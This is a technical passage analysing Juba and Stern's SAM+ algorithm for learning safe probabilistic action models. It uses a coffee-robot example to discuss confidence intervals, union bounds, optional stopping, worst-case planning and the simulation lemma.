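Juba and Stern prefer the special intervals for effects that occurred in every trial or in none because they are smaller, but at δ = 0.1 they are smaller only from the fourth trial on. With three trials and no occurrence, the general formula gives an upper end of 0.71 and the special one gives 0.77. The special formula is loose here because it replaces (1 − ε)^N with a simpler expression. Solving (1 − ε)³ = 0.1 directly gives 0.54. By 300 trials, the special formula and the direct solution agree to within half a percent.

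A bigger oddity is how much a single accident raises the upper end of the interval. After 300 trials without a soaking, the upper end is 0.008. If the robot had got wet once in those 300 trials, SAM+ would use the general formula, and the upper end would be 1/300 + 0.07, or 0.074, about nine times as high. Most of that jump comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which adds the same margin whether the event is rare or as likely as not. An exact calculation for one occurrence in 300 would put the upper end near 0.016. The error is on the cautious side, but it can lead a planner to avoid an action that really does go wrong only about once in 300 times.

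### The coffee robot's intervals

In their worked example, Juba and Stern set δ to 0.1 and apply SAM+ to leaving the office without an umbrella. They first use each of the four traces once, which gives three exits. They then use each trace 100 times, for 300 exits. Finally they take a more realistic set of 895 copies of T1, 95 of T2, 10 of T3 and 1,000 of T4, which contains 1,000 exits without an umbrella. Their example uses the general formula even for effects that always occurred. With the special interval for those effects, the results are:

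| Possible effect | True probability | 3 exits | 300 exits, equal copies | 1,000 exits, realistic mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot is outside | 1 | 0.23 to 1 | 0.992 to 1 | 0.998 to 1 |
| Robot is wet | 0.9 | 0 to 1 | 0.26 to 0.40 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Robot has an umbrella | 0 | 0 to 0.77 | 0 to 0.008 | 0 to 0.002 |

The intervals for the robot having coffee and for the user having coffee are the same as the one for the umbrella, since none of these effects ever occurred. Three exits give the planner almost no information. For wetness, the formula gives 1/3 ± 0.71, which covers every possible probability. With 300 exits, the margin falls to 0.07, and the probability of an umbrella appearing is at most 0.8 percent. The model still allows such spurious effects, but a planner that assumes the worst never relies on them, because the lower end of their interval is zero.

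The wetness interval in the fourth column, 0.26 to 0.40, is narrow but excludes the true probability of 0.9. The error comes from the data rather than the formula. With equal numbers of T1, T2 and T3, one exit in three is wet, and a robot walking through this rain would practically never produce such a record. Juba and Stern point out that T1 is more likely than the other two and that equal numbers may be unrealistic, so they add the last set. In that set, 895 of 1,000 exits are wet, and the interval contains 0.9.

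The intervals are valid for unfiltered traces. Selecting a balanced set of examples breaks the guarantee, and so does discarding traces that missed the goal. If the designers did the latter, only ten exits without an umbrella would remain in the realistic set, all of them dry, and SAM+ would put the chance of getting wet between 0 and 0.23.

The number of traces is also a poor guide to the width of a particular interval. The realistic set has 2,000 traces, but the robot walks back without an umbrella in only 105 of them, because it usually gets wet on the way out and the trace ends there. It gets wet on 95 of those returns, so the interval is 0.905 ± 0.12, three times as wide as for leaving without an umbrella. The robot leaves with an umbrella 1,000 times and never gets wet, so the risk is at most 0.0023. By these intervals, the robot has at least a 78 percent chance of getting wet on each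 walk without the umbrella, and taking the umbrella on the way out cuts that to less than 1 percent.

The equal-copies set also reveals a mistake in the algorithm printed in the 2022 paper. The algorithm uses the "always occurred" interval if the literal has newly appeared at least once and was present after every use of the action in which it was present *before*. The second condition tests whether the literal persists, not whether the action reliably produces it. No robot in these traces leaves the office already wet, so wetness meets this condition automatically. The printed rule would therefore put the chance of getting wet between 0.992 and 1, although only 100 of the 300 exits ended in a soaking. The interval should instead apply when the literal was absent before N uses of the action and present after all N, which matches the count used in the proof. Programs based on the paper should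 use this version.

### Running time

SAM+ needs a single pass through the data. For each triple it removes from the action's preconditions any literal that was absent, and it updates the two counts for each fluent. At the end it computes the intervals from the counts. Juba and Stern give the running time as

O((m + |A|) · |F|),

where m is the number of action triples, |A| the number of actions and |F| the number of fluents. The realistic coffee set contains 6,220 triples, so the bound comes to about 31,000 elementary steps, a trivial amount of work for any computer. Unlike Pasula and colleagues' learner, SAM+ has nothing to search for, since the independence assumption lets it treat each literal separately. New traces are also easy to add, because the learner only has to update the counts and the lists of preconditions.

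### Extensions that Juba and Stern sketch

The algorithm as described treats "drive truck 1 from A to B" and "drive truck 2 from A to B" as unrelated actions. Juba and Stern say that it is straightforward to use actions with parameters instead, as Juba and colleagues did for fixed effects. In one of their examples, with a truck, a package and three locations, a single trace with two drives is enough to recover the real model of driving between any two places. With random effects, parameters would also make the intervals narrower. Ten trucks with 30 recorded drives each would give one interval based on 300 trials, with a margin of 0.07, instead of ten separate intervals with margins of 0.22. This assumes that all trucks behave alike, so the combined estimate would not show that one truck had bad brakes.

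The extension requires that no recorded action have the same object in two places. Suppose a cleaning action takes two tables, and the record shows that table 1 was clean after the action was used with table 1 in both places. The action may clean the first table, the second, or both. When effects are fixed, Juba and colleagues can sometimes work out which. If the robot later applies the action to a clean table and a dirty one, in that order, and the dirty one stays dirty, then the action does not clean the second table, so it must clean the first. With random effects this deduction fails, because the action might clean the second table most of the time but have failed to this time.

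Juba and Stern also consider effects that depend on the situation, such as an exit that wets the robot only if it is raining. They say that SAM+ can handle these if each effect depends on a small, fixed number of fluents, using a technique that Strehl, Diuk and Littman published in 2007. The learner would then estimate a separate probability for each combination of those fluents' values. Two relevant fluents give four combinations, and dividing the observations from the same traces among them makes each N smaller and each interval wider. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) covers learning safe models with such effects when actions are deterministic.

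The method could also handle fluents with more than two values, which gives it a way to model a few facts that change together. The learner can treat three linked binary fluents as one variable with eight values and estimate the probability of each value. This works only for small groups, because each added fluent doubles the number of values, and learning an arbitrary pattern of dependence from data is computationally hard. Juba and Stern leave open whether a similar method could learn changes that the agent did not cause, or work in domains with continuous quantities.

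## Confidence in the model and the chance that one execution succeeds

Each interval that SAM+ computes has some chance of missing the true probability. A planner combines many intervals in one calculation, so all of them must be correct. Juba and Stern prove a safety theorem that bounds the chance that at least one interval in the model misses. Getting from this bound to the chance that the robot delivers the coffee takes a further step.

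### The safety theorem

The theorem has two parts. Write |F| for the number of fluents and |A| for the number of actions.

- Every action that the learned model allows is applicable in the real domain, whatever the traces.
- If SAM+ computes each interval with δ′ = δ/(2|F||A|), then with probability at least 1 − δ every interval contains the true probability.

The first part follows from the way SAM+ learns preconditions. For the second, |F| fluents give 2|F| literals, and each literal has one interval for each action, which makes 2|F||A| intervals. Each misses with probability at most δ′, so

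P(at least one misses) ≤ Σ P(interval i misses) ≤ 2|F||A| · δ/(2|F||A|) = δ.

The first inequality is the union bound. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. The two are equal when no two events can happen together, and any overlap makes the true chance smaller. The proof therefore doesn't need the intervals to be independent, which matters because they all come from the same traces, and the same exits from the office supply the counts for several literals.

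The planner needs this joint guarantee because it chooses between actions. If it compares five actions, each with a separate 90 percent interval, and the intervals miss independently, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent. The planner will tend to pick an action whose interval makes it look better than it is. When every interval is right, this error can't occur whichever policy the planner chooses, so the designers can plan for any number of goals without using up more of δ.

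Juba and Stern use a δ of 0.1 for each of the coffee domain's 70 intervals, so the union bound on the probability that at least one interval is wrong is 7. Since no probability exceeds 1, this bound guarantees nothing about the model as a whole. To have 90 percent confidence in all 70 intervals together, SAM+ has to use δ′ = 0.1/70, or about 0.0014, for each interval.

| Interval | δ = 0.1 for each interval | δ = 0.1 for all 70 |
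|---|---|---|
| Any mixed record, 300 trials | ± 0.07 | ± 0.11 |
| Effect never seen in 300 trials | 0 to 0.008 | 0 to 0.022 |
| Wet on leaving without umbrella, 895 of 1,000 | 0.86 to 0.93 | 0.83 to 0.96 |
| Wet on returning without umbrella, 95 of 105 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.72 to 1 |
| Wet on leaving with umbrella, 0 of 1,000 | 0 to 0.0023 | 0 to 0.0066 |

In the published example with 300 exits, the interval for the probability of an umbrella appearing runs from 0 to 0.008, but the corresponding single estimate is 0.01, which lies outside it. Juba and Stern computed the estimate with the divided δ and the interval with the undivided one.

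Maintaining joint confidence in a large domain widens the intervals only modestly, because the formulas depend on δ′ only through a logarithm. With 100 fluents and 1,000 actions there are 200,000 intervals, and the margin at 300 trials is 0.16, less than 1.5 times the margin for 70 intervals.

Statistical model checking, which estimates a system's properties from sample runs, also usually splits δ evenly over every probability and applies Hoeffding's inequality to each. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) shows that this method wastes data in two ways.

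One reason the interval is wide is that the inequality has to hold for every possible probability. An older method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses the exact distribution of the count. If 270 of 300 exits end in a soaking, its interval is roughly half as wide at the same δ′.

The other is the even split of δ across the intervals. Meggendorfer and colleagues use what they know about a system's structure to assign less of δ, or none, to some actions. In the coffee domain, only two of the 70 intervals can miss the true probability, the ones for getting wet without an umbrella on the way out and on the way back. Every other effect has a true probability of 0 or 1, and its interval always includes that value, because an effect that never happens gets an interval starting at 0 and one that always happens gets an interval ending at 1. If the designers knew which two effects were random, they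 could divide δ by 2 instead of 70, and the margin at 300 exits would be 0.08. SAM+ can't do this from the traces, because an effect that never appears in them may still be possible.

### From a correct model to a successful run

If every interval contains the true value, the real domain is one of the models the intervals allow. A policy's real chance of reaching the goal is then at least its worst-case success probability, which is its chance under the least favourable of those models.

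This bound involves two kinds of uncertainty: the randomness of the process and lack of knowledge about it. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with a player who picks one of several biased coins and wins if it lands heads. A player who knows the biases can pick the best coin and knows the chance of winning, but may still lose because the toss is random. A player who doesn't know the biases can't be sure which coin is best. With a learned model, the traces determine how much the planner knows about the actions' effects, and the outcome of each run is random, like a coin toss.

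The choice of problem adds a third source of chance:

| Source of chance | When it acts | Over many runs |
|---|---|---|
| Draw of the traces | Once, before SAM+ learns the model | All runs share the result |
| Draw of the problem | Whenever a new problem arrives | Averages out if the problems vary |
| Outcomes of actions | At every step of every run | Averages out |

Take δ = 0.05 and a policy with a worst-case success probability of 0.9 for the problem at hand. With probability at least 0.95 the model is right, and then the run succeeds with probability at least 0.9. If the model is wrong, the theorem gives no lower limit, so that case counts as zero:

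P(the run succeeds) ≥ 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855.

The probability 0.855 accounts for randomness in which traces are drawn and in how the run turns out. It doesn't account for randomness in which problem is drawn, because the problem is already known. Suppose instead that half of all problems have a worst-case success probability of 0.99 and the other half 0.81. The average is again 0.9, but someone who faces one of the harder problems every morning can count on a success probability of only 0.81.

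The safety theorem concerns only the randomness in the training data, since whether the true probabilities lie inside the intervals is settled before any run begins. In the introduction to their 2022 paper, Juba and Stern blur this with the randomness in execution when they describe the guarantee as holding "with high probability over both the training data and policy execution".

The calculation also assumes that the planner finds a policy with a worst-case success probability of 0.9 whatever traces are collected. The result can be very different if the designers use a model only when it contains such a policy. Suppose no policy in the real domain succeeds more than half the time. Then only a faulty model can give a worst-case figure of 0.9. Faulty models still make up at most 5 percent of all draws, but every model the designers use is faulty. So 1 − δ is the reliability of the whole procedure,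 from collecting traces to learning the model, not the chance that a particular encouraging result is correct.

### One model, a thousand runs

Suppose the robot uses the same policy 1,000 times. If the model is right and the real chance of success is exactly 0.9, about 900 runs succeed, and the total will usually be within 20 of that. If the traces were misleading, the real chance may be lower, and it would be lower in all 1,000 runs. Across both cases, the expected number of successes is at least 855, but a total close to 855 would be unusual.

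Two hypothetical manufacturers have 1,000 robots each. The first learns a single model and copies it to every robot. The second collects fresh traces for each robot and learns a separate model from them. In the worst case that the theorem allows, 5 percent of models are faulty and a robot with a faulty model always fails. Each robot then has a 0.855 chance of success on its first job, whichever company made it. The first company has a 95 percent chance of about 900 successes and a 5 percent chance of none. The second will have about 50 robots with faulty models and about 855 successes.

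More runs therefore don't reduce δ, because each run only samples the actions' random effects again, while δ concerns what the designers learned about those effects beforehand. The designers can reduce the risk of a faulty model only by collecting new traces or by choosing a smaller δ, which widens the intervals.

A total failure is an extreme case, since under the theorem the whole model fails even if one interval narrowly misses the true probability. Large misses are much rarer than small ones. If an effect's true probability is just above the upper end of the interval for an unseen effect, the chance that the effect never appears in the data is at most δ′. If the true probability is twice that upper end, the chance is at most δ′ squared, which is about one in two million for 70 intervals and δ = 0.05. So a faulty model will probably be slightly wrong about one or two effects, though a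 long plan can magnify small errors.

Runs can also reveal a faulty model. If the real chance of success is 0.9, then 80 or fewer successes in 100 runs will happen only about 0.2 percent of the time, so such a result is strong evidence against the model. This check is useful when 20 spilled coffees are acceptable. It would come too late for the nano-robots that deliver a drug inside a patient, because the model was supposed to prevent those failures.

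High confidence in a model can also mean high confidence that a plan will fail. In the realistic set of 2,000 coffee traces, with δ = 0.1 for all 70 intervals, the chance of staying dry is at most 0.165 on the way out without an umbrella and at most 0.281 on the way back. The designers can therefore be 90 percent confident that the four-step plan fails at least 95 percent of the time.

### When the number of trials depends on the outcomes

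If someone checks the robot's tally after every run and raises the alarm at the first bad-looking total, they can no longer rely on a figure like 0.2 percent, because each extra check is another chance to see a bad total through bad luck alone. The same problem causes the gap in the proof of SAM+'s safety theorem.

For mixed records, the proof uses an inequality that holds only when the number of trials is fixed in advance, but a policy may use past outcomes to decide when to stop. If traces have limited length, the running total in the proof is still zero on average when the policy stops. However, the interval depends on how often the total is far from zero, and a policy can stop at a point where the total is far from zero.

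*Confidence Horizons* (2026) locates the difference in the position of the words "for all". An ordinary interval satisfies the first line below, and a policy that chooses when to stop calls for the second:

for all n: P(p is in the interval after n trials) ≥ 1 − δ

P(for all n: p is in the interval after n trials) ≥ 1 − δ

In the first line, the 5 percent of histories that are misleading after 100 trials may be different from the 5 percent that are misleading after 200. Together they may make up nearly 10 percent of histories, and the share keeps growing as more values of n are included.

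Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Concentration Inequalities for Sequential Decision Problems*, simulated 1,000 random walks and found that about 25 percent crossed a Hoeffding bound with a 5 percent failure probability within the first 100,000 steps. They proved that with no limit on the number of steps, every walk eventually crosses the bound, so a rule that stops at the first crossing makes the bound fail with certainty.

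This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a random walk repeatedly strays from its mean. For a fair coin, the number of heads repeatedly differs from n/2 by about √(n · ln ln n / 2). Hoeffding's margin, as a number of heads, is √(n · ln(2/δ′) / 2). Because ln ln n grows without limit, the first expression eventually exceeds the second. With δ′ = 0.1/70, however, the two become equal only when ln n reaches 1,400, at which point n has more than 600 digits. For traces of practical length, the concern is that the true chance of a miss may be several times δ′.

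Kueffner and colleagues find the same mistake in most earlier work on statistical model checking that promises a result within a chosen error. Those methods collect runs, compute intervals, and collect more runs if the answer isn't precise enough, reusing the whole of δ each time. Kueffner and colleagues conclude that the published proofs are invalid. However, they could not find a case in which the programs built on Hoeffding's inequality reliably failed, which they attribute to the inequality being conservative.

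Every fix widens the intervals. The simplest fix divides δ′ equally among the possible numbers of trials. This is another union bound, and it needs an upper limit on the number of trials. Without a limit, the shares have to shrink as the number of trials, n, grows. *Concentration for sum of a random length sequence*, a worked solution to an exercise in Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook *Bandit Algorithms*, gives each n a share of δ′/(n(n + 1)), and these shares add up to δ′.

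A union bound over counts is wasteful because it treats the record after 301 trials as if it were unrelated to the record after 300. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, take advantage of the overlap. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each number of trials, that satisfies the second of the two conditions above. For outcomes scored 0 or 1, their simplest formula gives

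k/N ± 0.85 · √( (ln ln(2N) + 0.72 · ln(10.4/δ′)) / N ).

Howard and colleagues prove that such a sequence remains valid under any stopping rule. The following shows the drawback in the coffee domain, with 300 trials and δ = 0.1 for all 70 intervals.

| Method | Margin | Valid if outcomes affect the number of trials? |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, as in SAM+ | 0.110 | No |
| Union bound over up to 1,000 trials | 0.154 | Yes, up to 1,000 |
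| Union bound over every number of trials | 0.176 | Yes |
| Confidence sequence | 0.141 | Yes |

The confidence sequence is 28 percent wider than SAM+'s interval, so the robot would have to leave the office about 500 times instead of 300 to bring the margin back down to 0.11. For practical use, Howard and colleagues recommend other versions of the confidence sequence that take more computation but give narrower intervals.

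Kueffner and colleagues tested many such methods on standard models. Their implementation needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the best earlier method. Much of that gain isn't available to SAM+, because their program can choose which actions to try next and SAM+ can only use the traces it is given.

How much the gap matters depends on how the stopping point is chosen. Suppose a robot pushes a stuck door until it opens, and each push works with probability 0.5. A single trace has one success in N pushes, and its success frequency, 1/N, averages 0.69, well above the true value. If SAM+ pools a hundred such traces, it counts 100 successes in about 200 pushes, so the frequency is close to 0.5. A policy's decisions depend only on its own trace, so it can't time the end of the whole collection to favor a particular result. With many independent traces of limited length, the pooled frequency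 behaves almost as if the number of trials had been fixed.

The designers, however, can see all the traces. If they keep collecting until the planner finds a policy with a worst-case success probability of 0.9, they are stopping when the intervals look favourable, and pooling the traces no longer helps. They should either fix the number of traces in advance or use confidence sequences for the mixed records. SAM+'s intervals for effects that always or never occurred need no correction.

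### When the domain changes

The theorem also assumes that the traces and all later runs share one action model. Suppose the designers record 1,000 exits in a dry summer and the robot gets wet in 100 of them. With δ = 0.1 for all 70 intervals together, SAM+ computes an interval of 0.04 to 0.16 for the chance of getting wet. In autumn the true chance rises to 0.9. The interval was correct for the summer but is now wrong, and δ doesn't cover that risk. Recording 100,000 exits in the same summer would only have narrowed the interval to between 0.094 and 0.106.

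The interval can also be misleading if the probability changes during collection. If the designers record 500 exits in summer and 500 in autumn, they will see about 500 soakings, and the interval will be 0.5 ± 0.06. This is a good estimate of the average probability over the whole period. A confidence sequence also covers that average in Howard and colleagues' general setting, where the probability may differ from trial to trial. But the interval contains neither the summer probability nor the autumn probability, and the autumn one applies when the robot will be walking.

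The weather can mislead SAM+ even when the climate is steady. Suppose that it rains on 90 percent of days, a robot without an umbrella gets wet on every rainy day and never on a dry one, and the model has no fluent for rain. Over the year, the chance of getting wet is 0.9. If the designers record all 300 exits on one day, there is a 10 percent chance that the day is dry, in which case SAM+ would put the chance of getting wet between 0 and 0.022. The formula allows the range to miss the true chance with probability 0.0014, but this miss happens 10 percent of the time, because 300 exits on the same day give no more information about the weather than one exit does. Recording one exit on each of 300 randomly chosen days would restore the guarantee for a robot that goes out once on a random day. A robot that goes out several times in one day would still have the same weather each time, which the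 model can't express without a fluent for rain.

The learned model stays safe when goals or start states change, because its intervals describe what actions do. If users start asking for tea, the intervals are still correct, although the model may contain no policy for getting it. But even the certainty about preconditions, which needs no δ, depends on the domain staying the same. If the building's owner fits a lock that needs a key card, the model will still allow the robot to walk in without one.

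Kueffner and colleagues leave changing probabilities to future work. If the designers can put a limit on the change, they can widen each interval by that much at both ends. If they believe that no probability has moved by more than 0.05 since training, an interval from 0.04 to 0.16 becomes 0 to 0.21. They can't use the traces to confirm that limit, since all the traces come from before the change. The designers can also keep recording and compare new outcomes with the old intervals. In the autumn example, three soakings in the first three exits would be reason to suspect a change, since the chance of that is only about 0.4 percent even at the top of the summer interval.

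## How risk and error build up over a long plan

An interval model describes one action at a time, but the user wants to know whether a whole plan will reach its goal. A longer plan has more steps at which a random effect can make it fail, and small errors in the model's probabilities accumulate from step to step. The failure probability δ, however, does not depend on the plan's length.

### Planning for the worst case

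A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model for choosing actions when their outcomes are random. It gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, studied how to plan without knowing these probabilities exactly. They gave procedures for a cautious planner, which assumes the least favourable probabilities (max–min), and for an optimistic one, which assumes the most favourable (max–max). White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, remarked that models with imprecise probabilities seem well suited to statistical confidence limits, which SAM+ produces.

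With only the coffee robot's four original traces, the interval for the probability of getting wet without an umbrella runs from 0 to 1. The optimistic planner therefore assumes that the robot stays dry and has no reason to include picking up the umbrella. For the cautious planner, every policy has a worst-case success probability of zero, so it has no basis for choosing between them. It needs more data to be useful, but it never recommends a policy merely because the traces contain little information about it.

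A cautious planner works backwards from the goal. Let V_t(s) be the highest worst-case chance of reaching the goal from state s within t steps. This is 1 wherever the goal already holds. In any other state V_0(s) is 0, and

V_t(s) = max_a min_P Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{t−1}(s′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′. For each action that the model allows in s, the planner finds the probabilities within the intervals that make the action look worst. It then keeps the action whose worst result is best. If the model allows no action, the value is 0.

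Delgado, Sanner and de Barros (2011), in *Efficient Solutions to Factored MDPs with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, use the same recursion with rewards in place of a goal. They point out that the least favourable probabilities can change from step to step, even for the same action. Suppose a plan needs an action to produce an effect the first time it is used but not the second, and the interval for that effect runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If the effect has the same probability p both times, the plan succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is at least 0.24. The recursion uses 0.4 for the first time and 0.6 for the second, which gives 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.16.

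SAM+ assumes fixed probabilities, so 0.16 is lower than necessary, though still a valid lower bound. The extra caution is useful because the bound still holds if the real probabilities change within their intervals. Delgado and colleagues give the example of a traffic-light controller. The share of cars that turn at a junction differs between holidays and working days, and the controller may lack information about which kind of day it is.

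Finding the least favourable probabilities is the planner's slowest step. With independent effects, the probability of a next state is a product with one factor for each fluent, so the planner has to minimise a sum of products. The minimum always occurs with every factor at one end of its interval. The number of combinations of ends doubles with each added fluent, from 32 for five fluents to about a billion for 30. Delgado and colleagues identify this repeated minimisation as the bottleneck and use approximations to speed it up. Their methods ran up to 100 times faster than methods that list every state.

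The problem is easier when the model gives a probability interval for each next state directly. *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000) treats this case. The planner can then sort the next states from worst to best and give the worst ones as much probability as their intervals allow. That requires a list of all 2^|F| states, which is manageable for the coffee robot but too long for a warehouse. More recently, *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, by Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, uses the independence between parts of a system both to solve such models and to learn them, though its learner interacts with the environment instead of relying on old traces.

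### A simpler bound

Juba and Stern also use a cruder bound that needs no minimisation. They multiply the lower bounds on the transition probabilities in each trace that reaches the goal, then add up these products. No model in the family can make a trace less likely than its product, so the sum never exceeds the worst-case success probability.

Take the realistic set of 2,000 coffee traces, with δ = 0.1 for all 70 intervals together. On the four-step plan without an umbrella, the interval for getting wet on the way back reaches up to 1, so the plan's worst-case success probability is zero. On the five-step plan with the umbrella, every effect either always or never occurred. The robot takes five actions, and at each one all five fluents have to turn out as expected. That makes 25 intervals, each about 0.0066 wide, so the simple bound is

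(1 − 0.0066)^25 ≈ 0.85.

The recursion gives a better figure, just above 0.95, because most surprises do no harm. If the robot fails to pick up the umbrella, it can try again. If it has coffee before reaching the shop, it can skip the purchase. The plan fails only if the robot gets wet during any of the five actions, or loses the umbrella while leaving the office or buying coffee, before the walk back. These are seven chances of failure of at most 0.0066 each, or less than 5 percent in total. In the real domain the plan is certain to work, so the recursion understates its probability of success by about 4.5 percentage points and the simple bound understates it by about 15.

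### Chance compounds unless the policy can try again

Even a perfect model cannot remove the randomness of the domain. If a plan needs 100 outcomes, each with probability 0.99, and one failure ruins it, it succeeds with probability

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

Such a plan would succeed 95 percent of the time only if each action failed no more than about once in 2,000 attempts. More traces would make the estimate of the 0.99 success probability more precise, but the robot would still fail on 63 percent of its runs.

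If a failure leaves the robot where it was, the robot can repeat the action, and getting all 100 intended outcomes takes 101 actions on average. Allowing five extra actions raises the chance of finishing from 37 to 99.9 percent.

Younes and colleagues' fuller coffee domain has both kinds of failure. In 10 percent of handovers the robot fails but keeps the coffee, and in another 10 percent the coffee is lost. A robot that gives up after one attempt therefore succeeds 80 percent of the time. A robot that keeps trying while it still has the coffee succeeds 89 percent of the time (0.8/(0.8 + 0.1)). If it can also go back to the shop as often as necessary, and nothing can go wrong on the way, it is certain to succeed eventually.

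Retrying takes time. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, illustrate this with a two-state process where each step has a small chance Δ of moving from a worthless state to a valuable one. The move is certain to happen eventually, but it takes about 1/Δ steps. With Δ at 0.01, the process has a 37 percent chance of still being in the worthless state after 100 steps. A policy that can retry after every failure can therefore still fail if its number of steps is limited.

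A dead end is a state from which no policy can reach the goal, such as being wet for a coffee robot that has to stay dry. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings (Extended Version)* (2023) uses a driving domain in which each drive from one location to the next causes a flat tyre with probability 0.8. A car with a flat tyre can't move, and the driver can change the tyre only at a location that has a spare. Suppose the shortest route to the destination has two stops, neither with a spare. The car reaches the destination with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. A longer route with three stops and a spare at each has more random events, but none of them leads to a dead end, so the car is certain to arrive.

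A worst-case planner can count on retries too, provided that the lower end of the interval is above zero. Suppose a push opens a stuck door with a probability somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. One push has a worst-case success probability of only 0.2, but 20 pushes have

1 − 0.8^20 ≈ 0.99.

The plan is reliable even though the interval is very wide. If the interval started at zero, the worst case would stay at zero no matter how many pushes the plan included.

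SAM+ can also introduce dead ends that the real domain doesn't have. Suppose a failed push sets off a buzzer, and the buzzer was silent before every recorded push. SAM+ then makes silence a precondition of pushing, so the learned model allows only one attempt. It would allow a retry only if at least one trace included a push made while the buzzer was sounding.

### How much probability the intervals lose

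Errors in the estimated probabilities build up differently. If the estimated interval for the chance that a fluent changes at one step of a policy runs from ℓ to ℓ + w, the lower bounds are ℓ for a change and 1 − ℓ − w for no change. These add up to 1 − w, so probability w is left unassigned.

With independent effects, the lower bound for a next state is a product of such factors, one for each fluent. If no interval is wider than w, these lower bounds add up over all next states to at least

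(1 − w)^|F| ≥ 1 − |F|w.

One step therefore loses at most |F|w of the probability, and L steps lose at most L|F|w. The worst possibility is that all of the lost probability belonged to traces that reach the goal. If the policy's real success probability is p, and every interval contains its true value, then

p − L|F|w ≤ simple bound ≤ worst-case success probability ≤ p.

If the number of steps varies from run to run, L can be the average number of steps, because a run that has ended loses nothing more. The argument holds for any policy, as long as the model allows the policy's actions and the intervals the policy uses are narrow enough.

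Suppose a policy in the coffee domain takes ten steps and the designers will accept a loss of at most 0.05. With five fluents, L|F| is 50, so no interval may be wider than 0.001. The formulas for SAM+'s intervals then determine how many relevant triples each interval needs, meaning uses of the action in which the literal was absent beforehand. For a random effect the number is

N = 2 · ln(2/δ′) / w²,

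and for an effect that always or never occurred it is

N = ln(1/δ′) / w.

With a total δ of 0.1 across all 70 intervals, δ′ is 0.1/70 for each interval. The first row of the table gives the answer for ten steps, and the other rows show how it grows with more steps.

| Steps | Widest interval allowed | Triples for a random effect | Triples for an effect always or never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 14.5 million | 6,600 |
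| 20 | 0.0005 | 58 million | 13,100 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 1.45 billion | 65,500 |

A robot that left the office once a minute, day and night, would need about 28 years to record 14.5 million exits. The number for random effects quadruples when the plan's length doubles, while the other number only doubles.

These figures assume that every interval has the same width, which most policies don't need. The loss along a route is at most the sum of the widths of the intervals it meets. The umbrella plan meets 25 intervals, none of them for a random effect, so about 3,300 recorded trips with the umbrella bring its loss down to 0.05. The widths of intervals for actions that the policy never takes don't affect this bound.

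The loss is also a maximum, and many plans lose much less. With the 2,000 coffee traces, the umbrella plan could lose up to 25 × 0.0066, or about 0.16. The actual loss is 0.15 with the simple bound and less than 0.05 with the recursion.

### A gap in the completeness proof

Juba and Stern's proof that SAM+ is approximately complete starts from the same sum of products, but it treats the loss as a factor on each trace. For a trace of k steps, the proof takes the product of lower bounds to be at least

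(1 − k|F|w) · (the trace's true probability).

A limit on lost probability based on interval width can fail when the trace contains a rare outcome. Suppose a one-step trace depends on an effect with probability 0.002, and the interval for that effect runs from 0.0015 to 0.0025, a width of 0.001. With five fluents, the trace should lose at most 0.5 percent of its probability, but the lower end of the interval is 25 percent below the true value. If the effect has probability 0.001 and its interval runs from 0 to 0.001, the lower end makes the product zero, and the trace loses all its probability.

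Both absolute losses are tiny, at 0.0005 and 0.001. The additive argument uses the total absolute loss over all traces, so it requires no claim about any single trace. It gives the bound needed for the rest of the proof, p − L|F|w, so the theorem's conclusion still holds.

The additive version is slightly better than the published one. The proof uses a modified policy that stops whenever the recorded policy would take a rarely used action or enter a state where the intervals are too wide. Juba and Stern enlarge L a little to allow for these early stops, but this is unnecessary because stopping early can't increase the average number of steps.

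### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning has a well-known result of the same kind, the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh proved it in order to analyse a learner that explores an unknown environment and builds a model as it goes. They compare two models with the same N states. If every transition probability in one is within α of its value in the other, any policy earns nearly the same return over T steps in both. To keep the difference below ε, α has to be of the order of

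(ε / (N · T · G))²,

where G is the highest possible return. For reaching a goal, G can be 1.

Kearns and Singh first set rare outcomes aside in their proof. They call a transition small if its probability is at most some threshold β. A run of T steps crosses a small transition with probability at most βNT, so they exclude all such runs and count them as loss. Every remaining transition has a probability above β, so an error of α changes it by a factor between 1 − α/β and 1 + α/β. These factors multiply over T steps. They choose β = √α to balance the loss from excluded runs against the compounded error, which produces the square in their condition.

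Kearns and Koller (1999), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, extended the lemma to models that give a separate probability for each variable, as SAM+'s models do. The number of variables then replaces the number of states, which is a large reduction because 30 fluents give a billion states. They set small factors aside in the same way, and their condition contains the same squared term.

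The additive argument needs a width of only ε/(L|F|), with no square. The number of observations needed for an estimate grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. The number of visits to a state therefore grows as 1/ε⁴ under Kearns and Singh's condition, while the number of triples for a random effect grows as 1/ε² under the additive argument.

Lobel and Parr (2024) proved the best possible version of this bound in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* by tracking how much probability the two models still share. If the models disagree about at most a share d of the next states' probability at each step, they still share at least (1 − d)^t after t steps. Older proofs add d at every step, so after enough steps their bound on the lost probability exceeds 1 and becomes meaningless. For ten steps of the coffee robot with d = 5 × 0.001, the new bound on the loss is 0.049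 and the older one is 0.05, so adding is accurate enough. For 1,000 steps, the new bound is 0.993 and the older one is 5, and neither gives any useful assurance.

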